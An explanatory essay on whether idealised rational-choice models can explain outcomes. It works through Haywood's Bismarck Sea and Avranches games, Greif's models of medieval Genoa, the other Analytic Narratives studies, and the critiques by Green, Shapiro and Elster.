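# Can idealised rational-choice models explain outcomes, or do they only supply categories for causal hypotheses?

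## What is a rational-choice model, and when is an outcome explained?

A rational-choice model is a formal model that derives behaviour from the assumption that agents choose what best serves their preferences, given their beliefs and options. Economists, political scientists and some historians use such models to account for outcomes such as the timing of a civil war, the survival of a cartel or a change in how a country raises its army. More recently, researchers have modelled the rivalry among developers of artificial intelligence in the same way. The agents in these models calculate perfectly, and the settings are highly simplified. Because real people and settings are not like that, philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether such models can explain real events at all.

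Most of the models in the dispute are games. A game is a rational-choice model in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Lunde (2020) lists the parts of a game in *The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level*, a US Army monograph: two or more players, at least two courses of action for each, results that follow from the combination of choices, and a payoff for every player at the end. A payoff is a number that shows how highly a player ranks a result. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation in which the player might have to act. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

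### A convoy, two routes and three days

At the end of February 1943 the Japanese command set out to ship about 6,900 troops from Rabaul, its base on the island of New Britain, to Lae on the coast of New Guinea. The convoy could sail along the north or south coast of New Britain. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, could concentrate his aircraft on either side. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, modelled these two choices as a game. Haywood was then a US Air Force colonel, and Mongin credits him, in the 2019 handbook chapter *Analytic Narratives*, with the first application of game theory to events of war.

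The payoff is the number of days on which Kenney's aircraft can bomb the convoy. Kenney wants that number high and the Japanese commander wants it low, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, compares it to the pot in a game of poker.

| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
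| --- | --- | --- |
| Kenney concentrates north | 2 days | 2 days |
| Kenney concentrates south | 1 day | 3 days |

Bainbridge's teaching text *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (2016) gives the facts that determine the entries. The voyage takes three days by either route. On the northern route a storm hides the ships for the first day, while the southern sky stays clear. Aircraft waiting on the wrong side need a day to move across. If both sides go south, Kenney loses no time and has three days. If both go north, he loses a day to the storm and has two. If he waits in the north and the convoy goes south, he loses a day to the move and again has two. If he waits in the south and the convoy goes north, he loses a day to the storm and another to the move, and has one.

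The game can be solved with the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. Kenney is sure of at least two days of bombing if he goes north but only one if he goes south, so his maximin choice is north. The Japanese commander faces at most two days of bombing in the north and three in the south, so his maximin choice is also north. North against north is an equilibrium because neither commander would gain by switching alone. Kenney would lose a day of bombing, and the convoy would still be bombed for two days. In each of the other three cells, one of the commanders would have done better by choosing differently.

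Both commanders did go north. Allied forces sank all eight transports and four of the eight destroyers, and about 1,200 of the troops reached Lae.

The match is a little less exact than it looks, because there is a tie in the top row. If Kenney goes north, the convoy does equally well by either route. It could even draw lots, with up to an even chance of sailing south, and the pair of plans would still be an equilibrium. The reason to favour north is a further consideration that game theorists call dominance. North is never worse for the convoy than south, and it is better if Kenney goes south.

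Comparative statics means deriving how the equilibrium changes when one parameter of the model changes, such as the length of the storm. If the storm hides the northern route for only half a day, Kenney gets two and a half days of bombing when both sides go north, and one and a half when he goes south and the convoy goes north. The other two entries stay the same. No pair of fixed routes is then an equilibrium. If Kenney is in the north, the convoy prefers the south, so Kenney prefers the south too, but then the convoy prefers the north, and Kenney follows it. In the only equilibrium, the convoy chooses each route with probability one half and Kenney goes north with probability three quarters. If the storm lasts longer than a day, north is the better route for the convoy whatever Kenney does. Haywood's example is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, because his storm lasts just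 as long as Kenney needs to shift his aircraft.

In this game neither commander sees the other's choice before making his own. When players move in turn, an equilibrium can include plans that no sensible player would carry out. Suppose scouts had reported the convoy's route before Kenney placed his aircraft. The plan "concentrate north whatever the scouts report" is still part of an equilibrium. The convoy sails north, Kenney gets two days of bombing, and neither gains by changing his plan alone. But if the convoy did turn south, Kenney would get two days instead of three by keeping to his plan. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans because its strategies must form an equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points the players never reach. One finds it by working backward from the last move. Kenney would match whatever route he saw, so the convoy would face two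 days of bombing in the north or three in the south, and it therefore sails north. The "analytic narratives" project, launched by economists and political scientists in 1998, relied heavily on this concept.

### What the table leaves out

Solving a table like this is easy. The hard part, as Cantwell remarks, is reducing a complex military situation to a table, which modellers do by idealisation. An idealisation is an assumption that the modeller makes to simplify the model, and knows or suspects to be false of the case. Some idealisations come with the theory, such as the assumptions, mentioned by Lunde, that players are rational and decide with full information about the game. Others belong to Haywood's table, such as the assumption that Kenney's aircraft are all on one side or all on the other.

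The assumption that each day of bombing does equal damage did not hold in the battle. In Bainbridge's account, both sides believed from experience that damage rises in proportion to time. On 2 March bombers sank one transport and damaged two. On 3 March aircraft attacked at mast height, using heavy guns to silence the ships' defences, and hit all seven remaining transports. *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, Koudela's Hungarian study of Haywood's work, points out that the Japanese had not anticipated these methods.

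So the assumption is false but harmless, because the solution depends only on the order of the four entries, including the tie, and any rule on which more days bring more damage keeps that order. De-idealisation means replacing an idealisation with a more realistic assumption and checking whether the result still holds. Haywood's result still holds after this replacement, but it would not hold after a seemingly much smaller change, such as the storm clearing an hour early.

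Another idealisation in the table is that Kenney has no idea which way the convoy will go. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, planners had worked out the likely route from intelligence, and the naval history site navyhistory.au reports that Kenney ordered an analysis of known Japanese sea routes before he planned the attack. This knowledge doesn't change the solution, since north is both Kenney's cautious choice and his best reply to a convoy in the north, but it matters a good deal to why he chose north. Haywood wanted to compare game theory with American military doctrine, which told a commander to plan against what the enemy was capable of doing. Kenney's move is consistent with following that doctrine, but also with expecting the convoy in the north and acting on that guess about the enemy's intentions, which the doctrine warned against.

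### Avranches, 1944

The same difficulty is worse in Haywood's other case. In early August 1944 American forces were advancing out of Normandy through a narrow gap at Avranches. General Omar Bradley could pull troops back to reinforce the gap, send them east against the German line of retreat, or hold them where they were for a day. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge could attack the gap or withdraw. Haywood described the results without putting numbers on them, and his descriptions, as Koudela reproduces them, yield a ranking from Bradley's best (1) to his worst (6).

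| | Germans attack the gap | Germans withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley reinforces the gap | Gap holds (5) | Weak pressure on the retreat (4) |
| Bradley sends troops east | Germans cut the gap (6) | Strong pressure on the retreat (2) |
| Bradley holds for a day | Gap holds, Allies encircle the Germans (1) | Moderate pressure on the retreat (3) |

A cautious Bradley would hold, because the worst he could then get is moderate pressure on a retreating enemy. A cautious von Kluge would withdraw, because an attack could end in encirclement. But these two choices are not an equilibrium, because Bradley would do better to go east if von Kluge withdrew. Von Kluge would then do better to attack, which would make holding better for Bradley, which would in turn make withdrawing better for von Kluge. There is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each commander chooses at random with set probabilities,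 but finding it requires numerical payoffs, which Haywood did not give. Mongin is unsure what the analysis achieves as an explanation.

Koudela says that both generals decided rationally and that Hitler then forced von Kluge to attack. According to *The Mortain Counterattack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, Hitler ordered the attack on 2 August and von Kluge planned the operation, which began in the early hours of 7 August. If that is right, von Kluge did not have the choice that the table gives the German player.

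Bradley was also not quite the player that Haywood described. Ravid, in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (1990), reported that facts revealed long after Haywood wrote bear on the core of his paper. According to Mongin, the Allies had broken the German Enigma cipher, and Bradley knew of the orders that von Kluge had received. There is serious doubt about how much this helped him. By the account of the Warfare History Network, the intercepts showed that the Germans were discussing a counterattack but not when or where it would happen, the first specific message came only on the evening of 6 August, and Bradley himself thought the decrypts were of little use. Still, even a vague warning puts a commander in a different position from the one Haywood analysed, who knows only what his enemy could do.

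In the bottom row of the table, Bradley holds his troops in place if he knows nothing and fears the worst. He also does so if he is certain that the attack is coming, because that is how he encircles the Germans. We therefore can't tell from the move alone which state of mind produced it. A model fits an outcome when the outcome is among its solutions, but it explains the outcome only if whatever yields the solution in the model also brought about the outcome in the world.

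### Two tests of explanation

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular circumstances, all of which must be true or at least well supported. *What Are Analytic Narratives?* (Mongin 2016) applies a looser version of this test to game models. The assumptions of the game serve as hypotheses, and what follows from them should match the facts. One match is not enough, because a modeller can pick assumptions to suit the result, so other consequences of the same assumptions should match other facts. Mongin thinks the historical studies he reviews fall short of Hempel's full standard, which requires laws.

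The deduction in Haywood's convoy example is fairly strong, but the premises are weaker. If both commanders guard against the worst and believe the table, it follows that both choose north (with dominance settling the tie). There is some evidence for Kenney's caution that is independent of the outcome the model is meant to explain, since American doctrine prescribed something close to it. The table itself provides no comparable evidence for the Japanese side.

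Being able to deduce an outcome is not enough to explain it. One can deduce a storm from a falling barometer, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), instead requires a causal generalisation that shows what would have happened had the cause been different, and that continues to hold when someone intervenes to change the cause. Comparative statics can supply such counterfactuals, but they may be false. From Haywood's table one can derive that, without a storm, the convoy would have had no reason to prefer the north and should have tossed a coin. In January an earlier convoy to Lae had hugged the south coast. The Japanese planners chose the north coast for the next one, hoping the Allies would think it was bound for Madang, a port further along the New Guinea shore. If that hope decided the route, the ships would have gone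 north even under a clear sky, and the counterfactual would be false even though the equilibrium matched the history.

A less ambitious kind of explanation, the how-possibly explanation, shows how an outcome could have come about without showing that it did come about that way. The philosopher of history William Dray made the notion familiar in the 1950s. Haywood's table is a good example. It shows how a careful commander could have taken the same route, even though a defeat on that scale naturally suggests a blunder. Koudela goes further and concludes that American strategy, not a Japanese error, decided the battle. That is a how-actually claim, a claim about how the outcome did come about, and it needs evidence about why the people involved acted as they did.

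It also matters whether the outcome to be explained is a single event or a pattern. Mongin contrasts his own game about Waterloo, which concerns one decision that Napoleon took on one day, with studies of civil peace in medieval Genoa or of nineteenth-century conscription, where the players are clans and governments and the events span decades. Explaining a single decision depends on what a few people believed and were free to do, so one wrong assumption about them, such as Bradley's ignorance, can make the explanation fail. In a pattern, the oddities of individuals may cancel out. The model then has to explain a tendency, for instance that convoys choose the stormy route more often as storms get longer, and it might do so correctly for a hundred convoys while being wrong about why a particular one sailed north.

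On one view, an idealised rational-choice model can explain an outcome by identifying the mechanism behind it, provided the model's players, options and payoffs agree well enough with the evidence. Its simplifications, on this view, are no worse than those accepted in other sciences. On the opposing view, a model whose idealisations nobody has tested explains nothing by itself. It supplies at most the categories for stating a causal hypothesis, and explanation begins when someone tests that hypothesis against the case.

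## What did the analytic narratives project set out to show?

An analytic narrative is a study that explains a particular historical episode by combining a narrative with a formal rational-choice model. The economists Avner Greif and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and the political scientists Robert Bates, Margaret Levi and Barry Weingast popularised the term in their book *Analytic Narratives* (1998). According to *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (Bates, Greif and colleagues, 2000), scholars had until then mostly kept such models for countable behaviour or for situations that recur many times. The five wanted to show that a game-theoretic model can also explain a unique and important event, such as the breakdown of the American union before the Civil War, and that studying one such event can yield general hypotheses for others to test.

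The book treats a political institution as an equilibrium. A rule that a magistrate will govern a city for a year holds only if people with armed followers prefer obeying it to revolting, given how they expect others to respond to a revolt. The book therefore uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats.

### From the sources to the model and back

In *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, Levi and Weingast (2022) describe how the researcher first reads the historical sources to find out who the main actors were, what they wanted, which options they had at each point and what rules constrained them. The researcher then builds a game from this material, solves it, and derives how the equilibrium should shift when one condition changes. Finally, the researcher returns to the sources to check whether behaviour did shift in that way. Levi and Weingast insist on this last step.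 They say that many case studies contain a model, but that a case study without testable implications from comparative statics is not an analytic narrative.

If the evidence doesn't fit, the model has to change. Bates and colleagues add that a narrative which appeals too often to forces outside the model is a reason to reject the theory. They also advise against ready-made games such as the prisoner's dilemma, because the same game can end with a problem solved or unsolved depending on the context.

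The book's introduction sets five questions for judging an analytic narrative. Do the assumptions fit the known facts? Do the conclusions follow from the assumptions? Do the data support the model's other implications? Does the account do better than rival explanations? Does it apply to other cases? Formal modelling helps most with the second question, since anyone can check a derivation. Bates and colleagues concede that generality is the weakest point, because each chapter shows how a model can organise the narrative of one important moment, but none goes far in showing how to do the same for another.

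An example in the book's appendix shows why the model alone can't establish which explanation is right. A country keeps a large, expensive army, and its neighbour doesn't attack. The army may deter the neighbour, or the neighbour may never have had any interest in attacking, in which case the army is a waste of money. Both explanations are consistent with the absence of an attack. In a passage that Levi and Weingast quote, the authors write that to choose between them "we must move outside the game and investigate empirical materials."

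### Genoa

Greif's chapter on medieval Genoa has the most fully developed models in the book. Shortly after 1096 the Genoese set up a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. The city was at peace until 1164, when civil war broke out. Most of the fighting took place in 1164–69 and 1189–94. In 1194 Genoa accepted a podestà, an outsider who governed the city as military leader, judge and administrator, usually for one year. Under this system the city remained relatively orderly into the fourteenth century.

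Greif asks why the leading clans cooperated under the consuls and later fought under the same constitution, and why a hired outsider, the podestà, could then pacify them. In *Building a State* (2006), he rejects two answers historians had given to the second question. Vito Vitale saw the podestà as an administrator and credited the peace to the gains from cooperation, but those gains had not kept the peace under the consuls. Jacques Heers credited the podestà's military power, but a podestà strong enough to subdue the clans could have made himself dictator, and none tried.

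The first game has two players, the Maneciano and Carmadino clans. Both earn money from joint piracy and from trading privileges, such as the use of ports and lower customs duties. Foreign rulers granted these privileges to cities whose navies they wanted on their side or at least neutral. The clans must cooperate to win new privileges, and each new privilege reduces their income from piracy, because Genoa can't raid a ruler who has granted it one. Every year each clan takes its share of the income, spends some of it on armed supporters, and decides whether to attack the other. A war is costly for both and ends joint piracy. The winner gets all future income from privileges, and the loser gets nothing.

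A clan keeps the peace if

*its yearly share − its spending on arms ≥ its chance of winning × the yearly value of controlling the city − the cost of war, spread over the years.*

Greif calls the outcome a mutual-deterrence equilibrium when this holds for both clans and neither can gain by arming less. New privileges make the equilibrium harder to sustain, because they raise the value of controlling the city and lower the piracy income that a war would destroy. Each clan must then spend more on arms to deter the other, so a clan may prefer not to seek new privileges even when they are profitable.

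Greif treats the threat from the German Emperor as a parameter. He assumes that the two clans together can ignore this threat, but that a clan ruling alone after a civil war would have to arm against the Emperor and might have to fight him. A greater threat therefore makes control of the city worth less.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Genoa. Two equal clans split all income. War costs each of them the equivalent of 1 a year. An attacker has a 90% chance of winning against a clan that spends nothing on arms, and the chance falls steadily to 50% as that clan's spending rises to 1.5 a year. With few privileges, the city earns 6 from them and 3 from piracy. With more privileges, it earns 10 from them and 1 from piracy.

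| | Each clan's share | Value of attacking an unarmed clan | Arms each clan needs | Income left to each clan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few privileges, no threat | 4.5 | 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| More privileges, no threat | 5.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 1.5 | 4 |
| More privileges, Emperor costs a lone ruler 4 a year | 5.5 | 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4 | 0 | 5.5 |

Both clans prefer many privileges when the threat exists, but few when it doesn't, even though the city as a whole would then still earn more with many. Now suppose that the threat disappears after privileges have grown to 12 and piracy has ended. If one clan has a 65% chance of winning however heavily the other arms, attacking is worth 0.65 × 12 − 1 = 6.8 to it, more than its peaceful share of 6, so it attacks. Greif argues that offering that clan a larger share may not prevent the attack, because the extra income also buys it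 more supporters.

In his account of the first two periods, there was peace but little expansion of trade before 1154. That year Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to reimpose imperial control on the cities of northern Italy. The Genoese built walls, and both clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years. By 1162 the city had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. In 1164 civil war resumed in Germany, and the Emperor failed to arrive for a campaign against Sicily for which Genoa had prepared a fleet. The clans went to war with each other that year.

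Greif's model implies that a threat from the Emperor should make the clans cooperate in acquiring trading rights as well as in defence. This is less obvious than the idea that a common enemy unites people, which was already familiar in the Middle Ages.

### The podestà as a third player

Greif needed a different game for the years after 1194 because the clans' conflict was unresolved. Clan 1 moves first and decides whether to challenge clan 2. If clan 1 does, clan 2 decides whether to fight. The podestà moves last and can try to stop clan 1, stand aside, or join clan 1 for a reward.

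In the peaceful equilibrium, clan 1 does not challenge clan 2. If it did, clan 2 would fight, and the podestà would fight on clan 2's side. If clan 2 gave in, the podestà would take whatever reward clan 1 could credibly offer, or stand aside if there was none. Clan 2 would fight because the podestà would otherwise abandon it, and clan 1 holds back because it would have to fight them both, so peace holds without either threat being carried out.

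Greif uses a small side game to show that the podestà's weakness makes it hard for clan 1 to buy his support. Once clan 1 has won with the podestà's help, it has no reason to pay him more than he could expect to gain by fighting it for the city. A weak podestà could expect to gain nothing, so he has no reason to believe a promise of a large bribe.

Let *q* be clan 1's chance of beating clan 2 and the podestà together. The equilibrium requires that

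- the podestà prefers fighting to a bribe: (1 − *q*) × his wage − the cost of war ≥ the largest bribe that clan 1 can credibly promise;
- clan 2 prefers fighting to giving in: (1 − *q*) × the value of its future peaceful income ≥ the cost of war;
- clan 1 prefers peace: *q* × (the value of controlling the city − the value of its future peaceful income) ≤ the cost of war.

Greif gives the last condition only in words, but it follows from his payoffs if a failed attack leaves clan 1 with its old share.

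In another invented example, future peaceful income is worth 25 to each clan, and control of the city is worth 50 to a clan and 40 to the podestà. War costs each participant 3, and the podestà's wage is 4. Clan 1 would beat clan 2 and the podestà together one time in ten, and the podestà alone would beat clan 1 one time in twenty. Fighting beside clan 2 is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 to the podestà. Clan 1 can't credibly promise him any bribe, because fighting clan 1 alone would gain him only 0.05 × 40 = 2 and cost him 3. Clan 2 expects 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 from fighting, well above the war's cost of 3. Clan 1 would gain 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 from a challenge and lose 3. All three conditions hold.

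The podestà can be neither too strong nor too weak. If he had a one-in-five chance of beating clan 1 alone, clan 1 could credibly promise him 0.2 × 40 − 3 = 5, and he would accept. If he were so weak that clan 1 had a one-in-five chance of beating him and clan 2 together, clan 1 would attack, because its expected gain of 0.2 × 25 = 5 would exceed the cost of the war.

The example's odds also make sense only if the larger force wins nearly every time. A podestà with a little over half a clan's strength would then almost always lose alone, but would decide the fight as an ally. If the chances of winning were proportional to strength, clan 1 would win about two times in five against both opponents together, and it would attack.

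Mongin doubts that the order of moves corresponds to anything that happened. "Challenge", "fight" and "prevent" are hardly actions that a clan or a podestà took on a particular day, and the podestà moves last for theoretical convenience. The game may still correctly describe what each side expected of the others. But then it can't count as reconstructing a sequence of events, and the authors chose games in which players move in turn partly for that purpose.

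### Which of Greif's assumptions have support in the archive?

Genoa's unusually good records, which include annals by contemporaries, treaties, lists of consuls and notaries' registers, support much of what Greif assumes about the setting. Genealogies and consul lists confirm that the two clans were prominent. Trading privileges did depend on naval power. A document from 1143 shows clans fortifying themselves against one another in the middle of a long peace, which makes sense if arms were keeping that peace.

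The podestà's terms of employment fit the second game closely. The commune paid him generously, and he brought enough soldiers to matter but not a large force. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, buy property or trade in Genoa. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then leave for several years. Critics object that the podesteria (government by a podestà) was the German Emperor's idea. The first podestà was an imperial appointee, but the Genoese evidently had their own reasons for keeping the office. When he died, they chose a successor without consulting the Emperor, and they defied the Emperor when he objected.

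Evidence also supports some of the model's other implications. One is that a clan that profits most from existing privileges should lose interest in new ones. After the First Crusade the Manecianos took over Genoa's possessions in the East, and after 1122 they almost disappeared from the consulate. The Carmadinos, who replaced them, looked for privileges in Spain, and Genoa stayed out of the Second Crusade. Another implication is that a city with one dominant clan should expand faster, because that clan has no equal to deter. The Visconti held 65% of the known leadership posts in Pisa until 1153. Pisa's population was at most 60% of Genoa's, but by 1154 it had privileges from Byzantium to Spain, while Genoa had few outside the Crusader states and the western Mediterranean. This evidence is helpful, but it comes from only two cities, which may have differed in other ways.

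Other assumptions have weaker support or none:

- **Two unified clans.** Greif treats each clan as one actor for simplicity. Other clans sometimes led the factions, and the della Volta clan, which had married into both, helped to balance them after 1154. The Manecianos supplied only 18% of the consuls in the years when they "dominated" the office, and the Carmadinos 13% in theirs.
- **Joint piracy.** The fear of losing it is one of the two things that deter an attack in the first game. Genoa did send out pirate expeditions in the years 1102–05, when both clans held office, but Greif says we don't know whether the clans joined forces for them.
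- **The numbers.** No source gives the clans' chances of winning, the cost of war or how much they valued the future. Greif therefore offers no general proof that a peaceful equilibrium exists. He shows what such an equilibrium would be like if there was one.
- **The reasons.** The annalist Caffaro wrote that before 1154 the city was asleep and suffering from apathy. Greif reads this as a sign that the clans had no incentive to seek privileges, but the passage he quotes does not mention fear of the other clan. He is also careful to say only that the Genoese "arguably" kept the podestà weak to prevent collusion.

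The first game does not easily explain the events of 1194. The Emperor, now Henry VI, again pressured Genoa, but this time the Carmadinos refused to cooperate and threatened to found a rival commune until the city changed its institutions. Greif suggests that the collapse of 1164 had taught them not to rely on an outside threat. That is plausible, but the explanation comes from the narrative, because nothing in the first game allows a clan to learn from the past.

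### The other four studies

Rosenthal's chapter on royal finance in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century France and England presents a formal game between a king, who alone can start a war, and an elite, which decides whether to help pay for it. The game implies that wars are more frequent when the king controls a larger share of the revenue. Rosenthal compares this implication with the two countries' record, but Mongin finds it unclear how the model bears on the original question of why their political institutions changed at such different speeds. The game covers only the fiscal conflict behind England's revolution of 1688, leaving the rest to the narrative, such as the birth of a Catholic heir and William of Orange's claim to the throne.

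Levi asks why France, the United States and Prussia stopped letting men buy their way out of military service in the nineteenth century. She describes a bargain between the army, the government and a legislature that follows the prevailing coalition of social classes. She explains the reforms by a growing demand for troops and a middle class that turned from the old elites towards the workers. She gives no formal model, and critics such as the political theorist Jon Elster have called such studies little more than ordinary narratives.

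Weingast studies the balance rule in the US Senate, which kept the numbers of slave states and free states equal so that the South could block national policy. He uses a spatial voting model, which places the regions along dimensions such as economic interest and slavery, and two short games that show how a Southern veto changes what the other regions can agree on. He also narrates the rule's collapse, including the slave economy's inability to expand fast enough to supply new states. Levi and Weingast accept that nobody can test the rule directly because it is unique to one country, and they base their confidence in the account on its other implications.

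Bates studied the International Coffee Organization, which propped up coffee prices from 1962 to 1989 by setting export quotas. He began with a model of oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. The model fit Brazil and Colombia, the main producers, which had tried since the 1950s to hold back supply and get other exporters to do the same. But their attempt failed, and the organisation was formed only when the United States, the largest consumer, backed it. Because the model covered only sellers, it couldn't explain why a buyer would help raise the price it paid.

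Bates therefore replaced it with a model of political economy. According to Mongin's *Analytic Narrative* (2010), Bates tells the story of the organisation's birth three times, and each telling leaves something unexplained that leads to the next. In the first, the producers fail to organise the other exporters. In the second, they win over the US State Department by pointing to the danger of communism. But Congress still had reservations, so the third brings in the large American coffee companies, whose support secured the deal. Mongin judges that the formal arguments between these tellings are not proper models.

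Bates and colleagues present this change of model as a success of their approach, because the misfit showed what the first model lacked. They also admit that social scientists often know a great deal about a case before they build a theory of it. When Bates chose a model in which the United States would join, he already knew that it had, so its joining can't also test that model.

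## If a model's equilibrium matches the history, is the model supported?

A modeller who already knows how an episode ended, as Bates did with the coffee organisation, can usually find a game that ends the same way. When *Analytic Narratives* appeared, political scientists had been arguing for several years about whether such a match supports a model.

### Theories that fit whatever happens

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro started the argument with *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). They reviewed work on voter turnout, collective action, legislatures and elections, where rational-choice research was most sophisticated, and found much theory but few successful applications. One fault they described was post hoc theorising, which means revising a failed model until it fits the evidence.

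Voter turnout is the best-known example. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so a citizen who cares only about the result should stay at home unless voting takes almost no time or effort. Yet millions of people vote. A theorist can make the model fit by adding a payoff for doing one's duty, but could also have explained empty polling stations by making that payoff smaller. Green and Shapiro complained that it was hard to say what behaviour would not fit some version of the theory. They also objected to tests that included no serious rival explanation, and to theorists who abandon a subject without a theoretical reason when the evidence contradicts them. They proposed naming a rival explanation in advance and giving the model credit only in proportion to how credible the defeated rival had been.

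Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, grants that the theory has developed much faster than it has been tested, but denies that revising a failed model is a fault. Rationality alone means only that people have consistent goals and pursue them efficiently. Almost nothing follows from that, so a modeller has to add assumptions about what people want, what they know and how they feel about risk. If the model then conflicts with the evidence, the sensible conclusion is that one of these assumptions was wrong. Johnson also doubts that rational-choice models can be tested against theories of culture and norms, because those theories aren't developed well enough to serve as rivals. And a principled limit on where rational choice applies would require a general theory of when each mechanism operates, the kind of theory Green and Shapiro distrust.

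An example from Johnson's review shows how much freedom this leaves the modeller. Green and a co-author had found that self-interest hardly affects white Americans' opinions of court-ordered busing, which sent pupils to schools outside their own neighbourhoods to end racial segregation, though it does affect who joins protests against it. Johnson sketches a rational-choice explanation of the difference. Opposing busing in a survey takes almost no effort and may impress family and friends, and people may see busing as a sign that the government will interfere with them next. This is plausible, and he offers it only as a sketch. But a rational-choice explanation would have been even easier to find if self-interest had shaped opinions too. Supporting the sketch would require testing one of its added assumptions separately, for instance by checking whether people are less opposed to busing when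 their friends won't learn their answers.

Green and Shapiro's critics filled much of a double issue of the journal *Critical Review*, and *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996), edited by Jeffrey Friedman, reprints thirteen of the essays with a rejoinder. One complaint was that hardly anyone in political science could meet Green and Shapiro's strict standards. Another was that formal theory is valuable even before anyone tests it, because it exposes faulty reasoning, including their own habit of treating other collective dilemmas as prisoner's dilemmas. Cox (1999), in *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory*, argued that Green and Shapiro's book was better designed to illustrate bad methods than to show that rational choice theory had no empirical successes, and that the theory does have some. Hindmoor (2010), in *Major Combat Operations Have Ended*, describes attitudes to rational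 choice as a fundamental dividing line in the discipline during the 1990s.

A more constructive proposal from the same debate was to test whether the theory applies to a particular case instead of asking whether it predicts well in general. Analytic narratives attempt something like this, and the dispute over them was largely about what evidence would show that a model applies.

### Elster's objections and the authors' reply

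In *Rational Choice History*, Elster (2000) found *Analytic Narratives* too ambitious. The five authors replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*.

Elster asks for evidence of the actors' intentions and beliefs that is independent of what they did. The authors deny that they need it. They rely on behaviour and on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. They have a good practical case, since people often misdescribe their own motives, and for a twelfth-century clan there may be little evidence besides behaviour.

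But a choice depends on more than preferences. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* also lists physical constraints and beliefs, so people with different preferences may act alike if their beliefs differ too. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable", though other philosophers have challenged his arguments.

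Bates and colleagues unintentionally provide an example of the problem. In defending Rosenthal's study, they argue that the English revolution of 1688 could happen only because its outcome was uncertain. If James II had been sure that the elite would get rid of him, he would not have interfered with Parliament in 1687, and if the elite had been sure of losing, it would not have revolted. Both steps are reasonable, but they don't show that either side was uncertain. James would have acted the same way if he had been certain of success, and so would the elite if it had been certain of beating him. We need evidence of what the two sides thought to tell whether they were unsure or overconfident.

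Behaviour is even less informative about things that never happened. A long peace under the podestà doesn't show whether the clans feared him or had no wish to fight, just as the absence of an attack doesn't show whether an army deterred anyone. Bates and colleagues come close to admitting this in their reply to a different group of critics that same year. They tell researchers to get "a very good sense" of what the actors thought would happen if things went wrong, because the courses of action people avoid often determine the one they take. Following that advice seems to require the kind of evidence that Elster wants.

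Elster also wants the actors to be individuals instead of aggregates such as clans and elites, and he wants more realism about emotion and people's limited ability to calculate. The authors respond by asking how their assumptions, if false, led them to a wrong result.

This is partly fair. Every model contains false assumptions, and a critic who only lists them hasn't shown that the model's result depends on them. Haywood's convoy game falsely assumes that each day of bombing does equal damage, but this doesn't affect the result. Someone who objects to treating a clan as one player should be able to say what would change if its members had different interests. In Genoa, if clan leaders could not count on their own allies, the peace before 1164 might have lasted because neither side could organise an attack, whether or not the other side was armed. Emotion could also matter, since a clan angered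 by a killing might have gone to war whatever the Emperor was doing.

The authors' question is weak because "wrong result" is ambiguous. If it means a wrong outcome, they knew the outcome before they built the model and would have discarded a model that missed it, so a false assumption was unlikely to show up as a wrong result. If it means a wrong explanation, for instance that fear of retaliation kept the clans at peace, then a false assumption about what the clans feared makes the result wrong even though the clans were at peace. Similarly, Bradley held his troops at Avranches, as a cautious commander would in Haywood's table, but caution doesn't explain his decision if he knew the attack was coming.

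So the modeller can shift only part of the burden of proof to critics. A critic should identify the assumption that matters and describe another cause that would have produced the same behaviour. The modeller then needs evidence that favours the model's cause over the other one, and the match with the outcome does not provide it.

The last charge is that Bates and colleagues tell just-so stories, untested accounts that fit the known facts. The best defence is that a model has implications beyond the outcome it was built to explain. They say that an explicit model helps researchers notice facts that don't fit, and that each new model should make clear what data researchers still need. Greif's comparison of Genoa with Pisa is a small test of this sort.

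Weingast's explanation of the Kansas-Nebraska Act is harder to assess. In 1854 Democratic leaders gave in to the South and repealed the Missouri Compromise, which had barred slavery from part of the western territories. The decision did their party enormous damage. Weingast argues that they made it because they needed to restore the balance between slave and free states. According to Bates and colleagues, historians describe the late-night meetings but never ask why the leaders gave in. That makes Weingast's answer interesting, but the absence of rival explanations supports it only weakly, because the only available explanation can still be wrong.

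A reviewer of Elster's later book *Explaining Social Behavior* criticised its social science for resting largely on folk wisdom and on what literature teaches about human nature. If this criticism is right, it weakens the case for replacing game theory with Elster's approach, but it doesn't add support for the Genoese model.

### From an equilibrium to an event

Even if all the assumptions of a game were true, the outcome might not follow from them. Mongin points out that a game can have several equilibria for the same parameter values. In driving, for example, everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. The game therefore doesn't explain why the British keep left.

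A model with one equilibrium for each value of a parameter doesn't have this problem, because evidence about the parameter determines which equilibrium to expect. When every player can see all earlier moves and knows everyone's payoffs, working backward usually gives a single solution. The problem is more common in games of incomplete information, where players are unsure of one another's payoffs. An equilibrium of such a game includes the players' beliefs as well as their strategies, and more than one combination of beliefs and strategies may be consistent.

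Mongin proposes using the narrative to choose between the equilibria, provided that the facts used to choose are not the same facts that established what happened. If the only reason for selecting the peaceful equilibrium is that there was peace, the explanation is circular.

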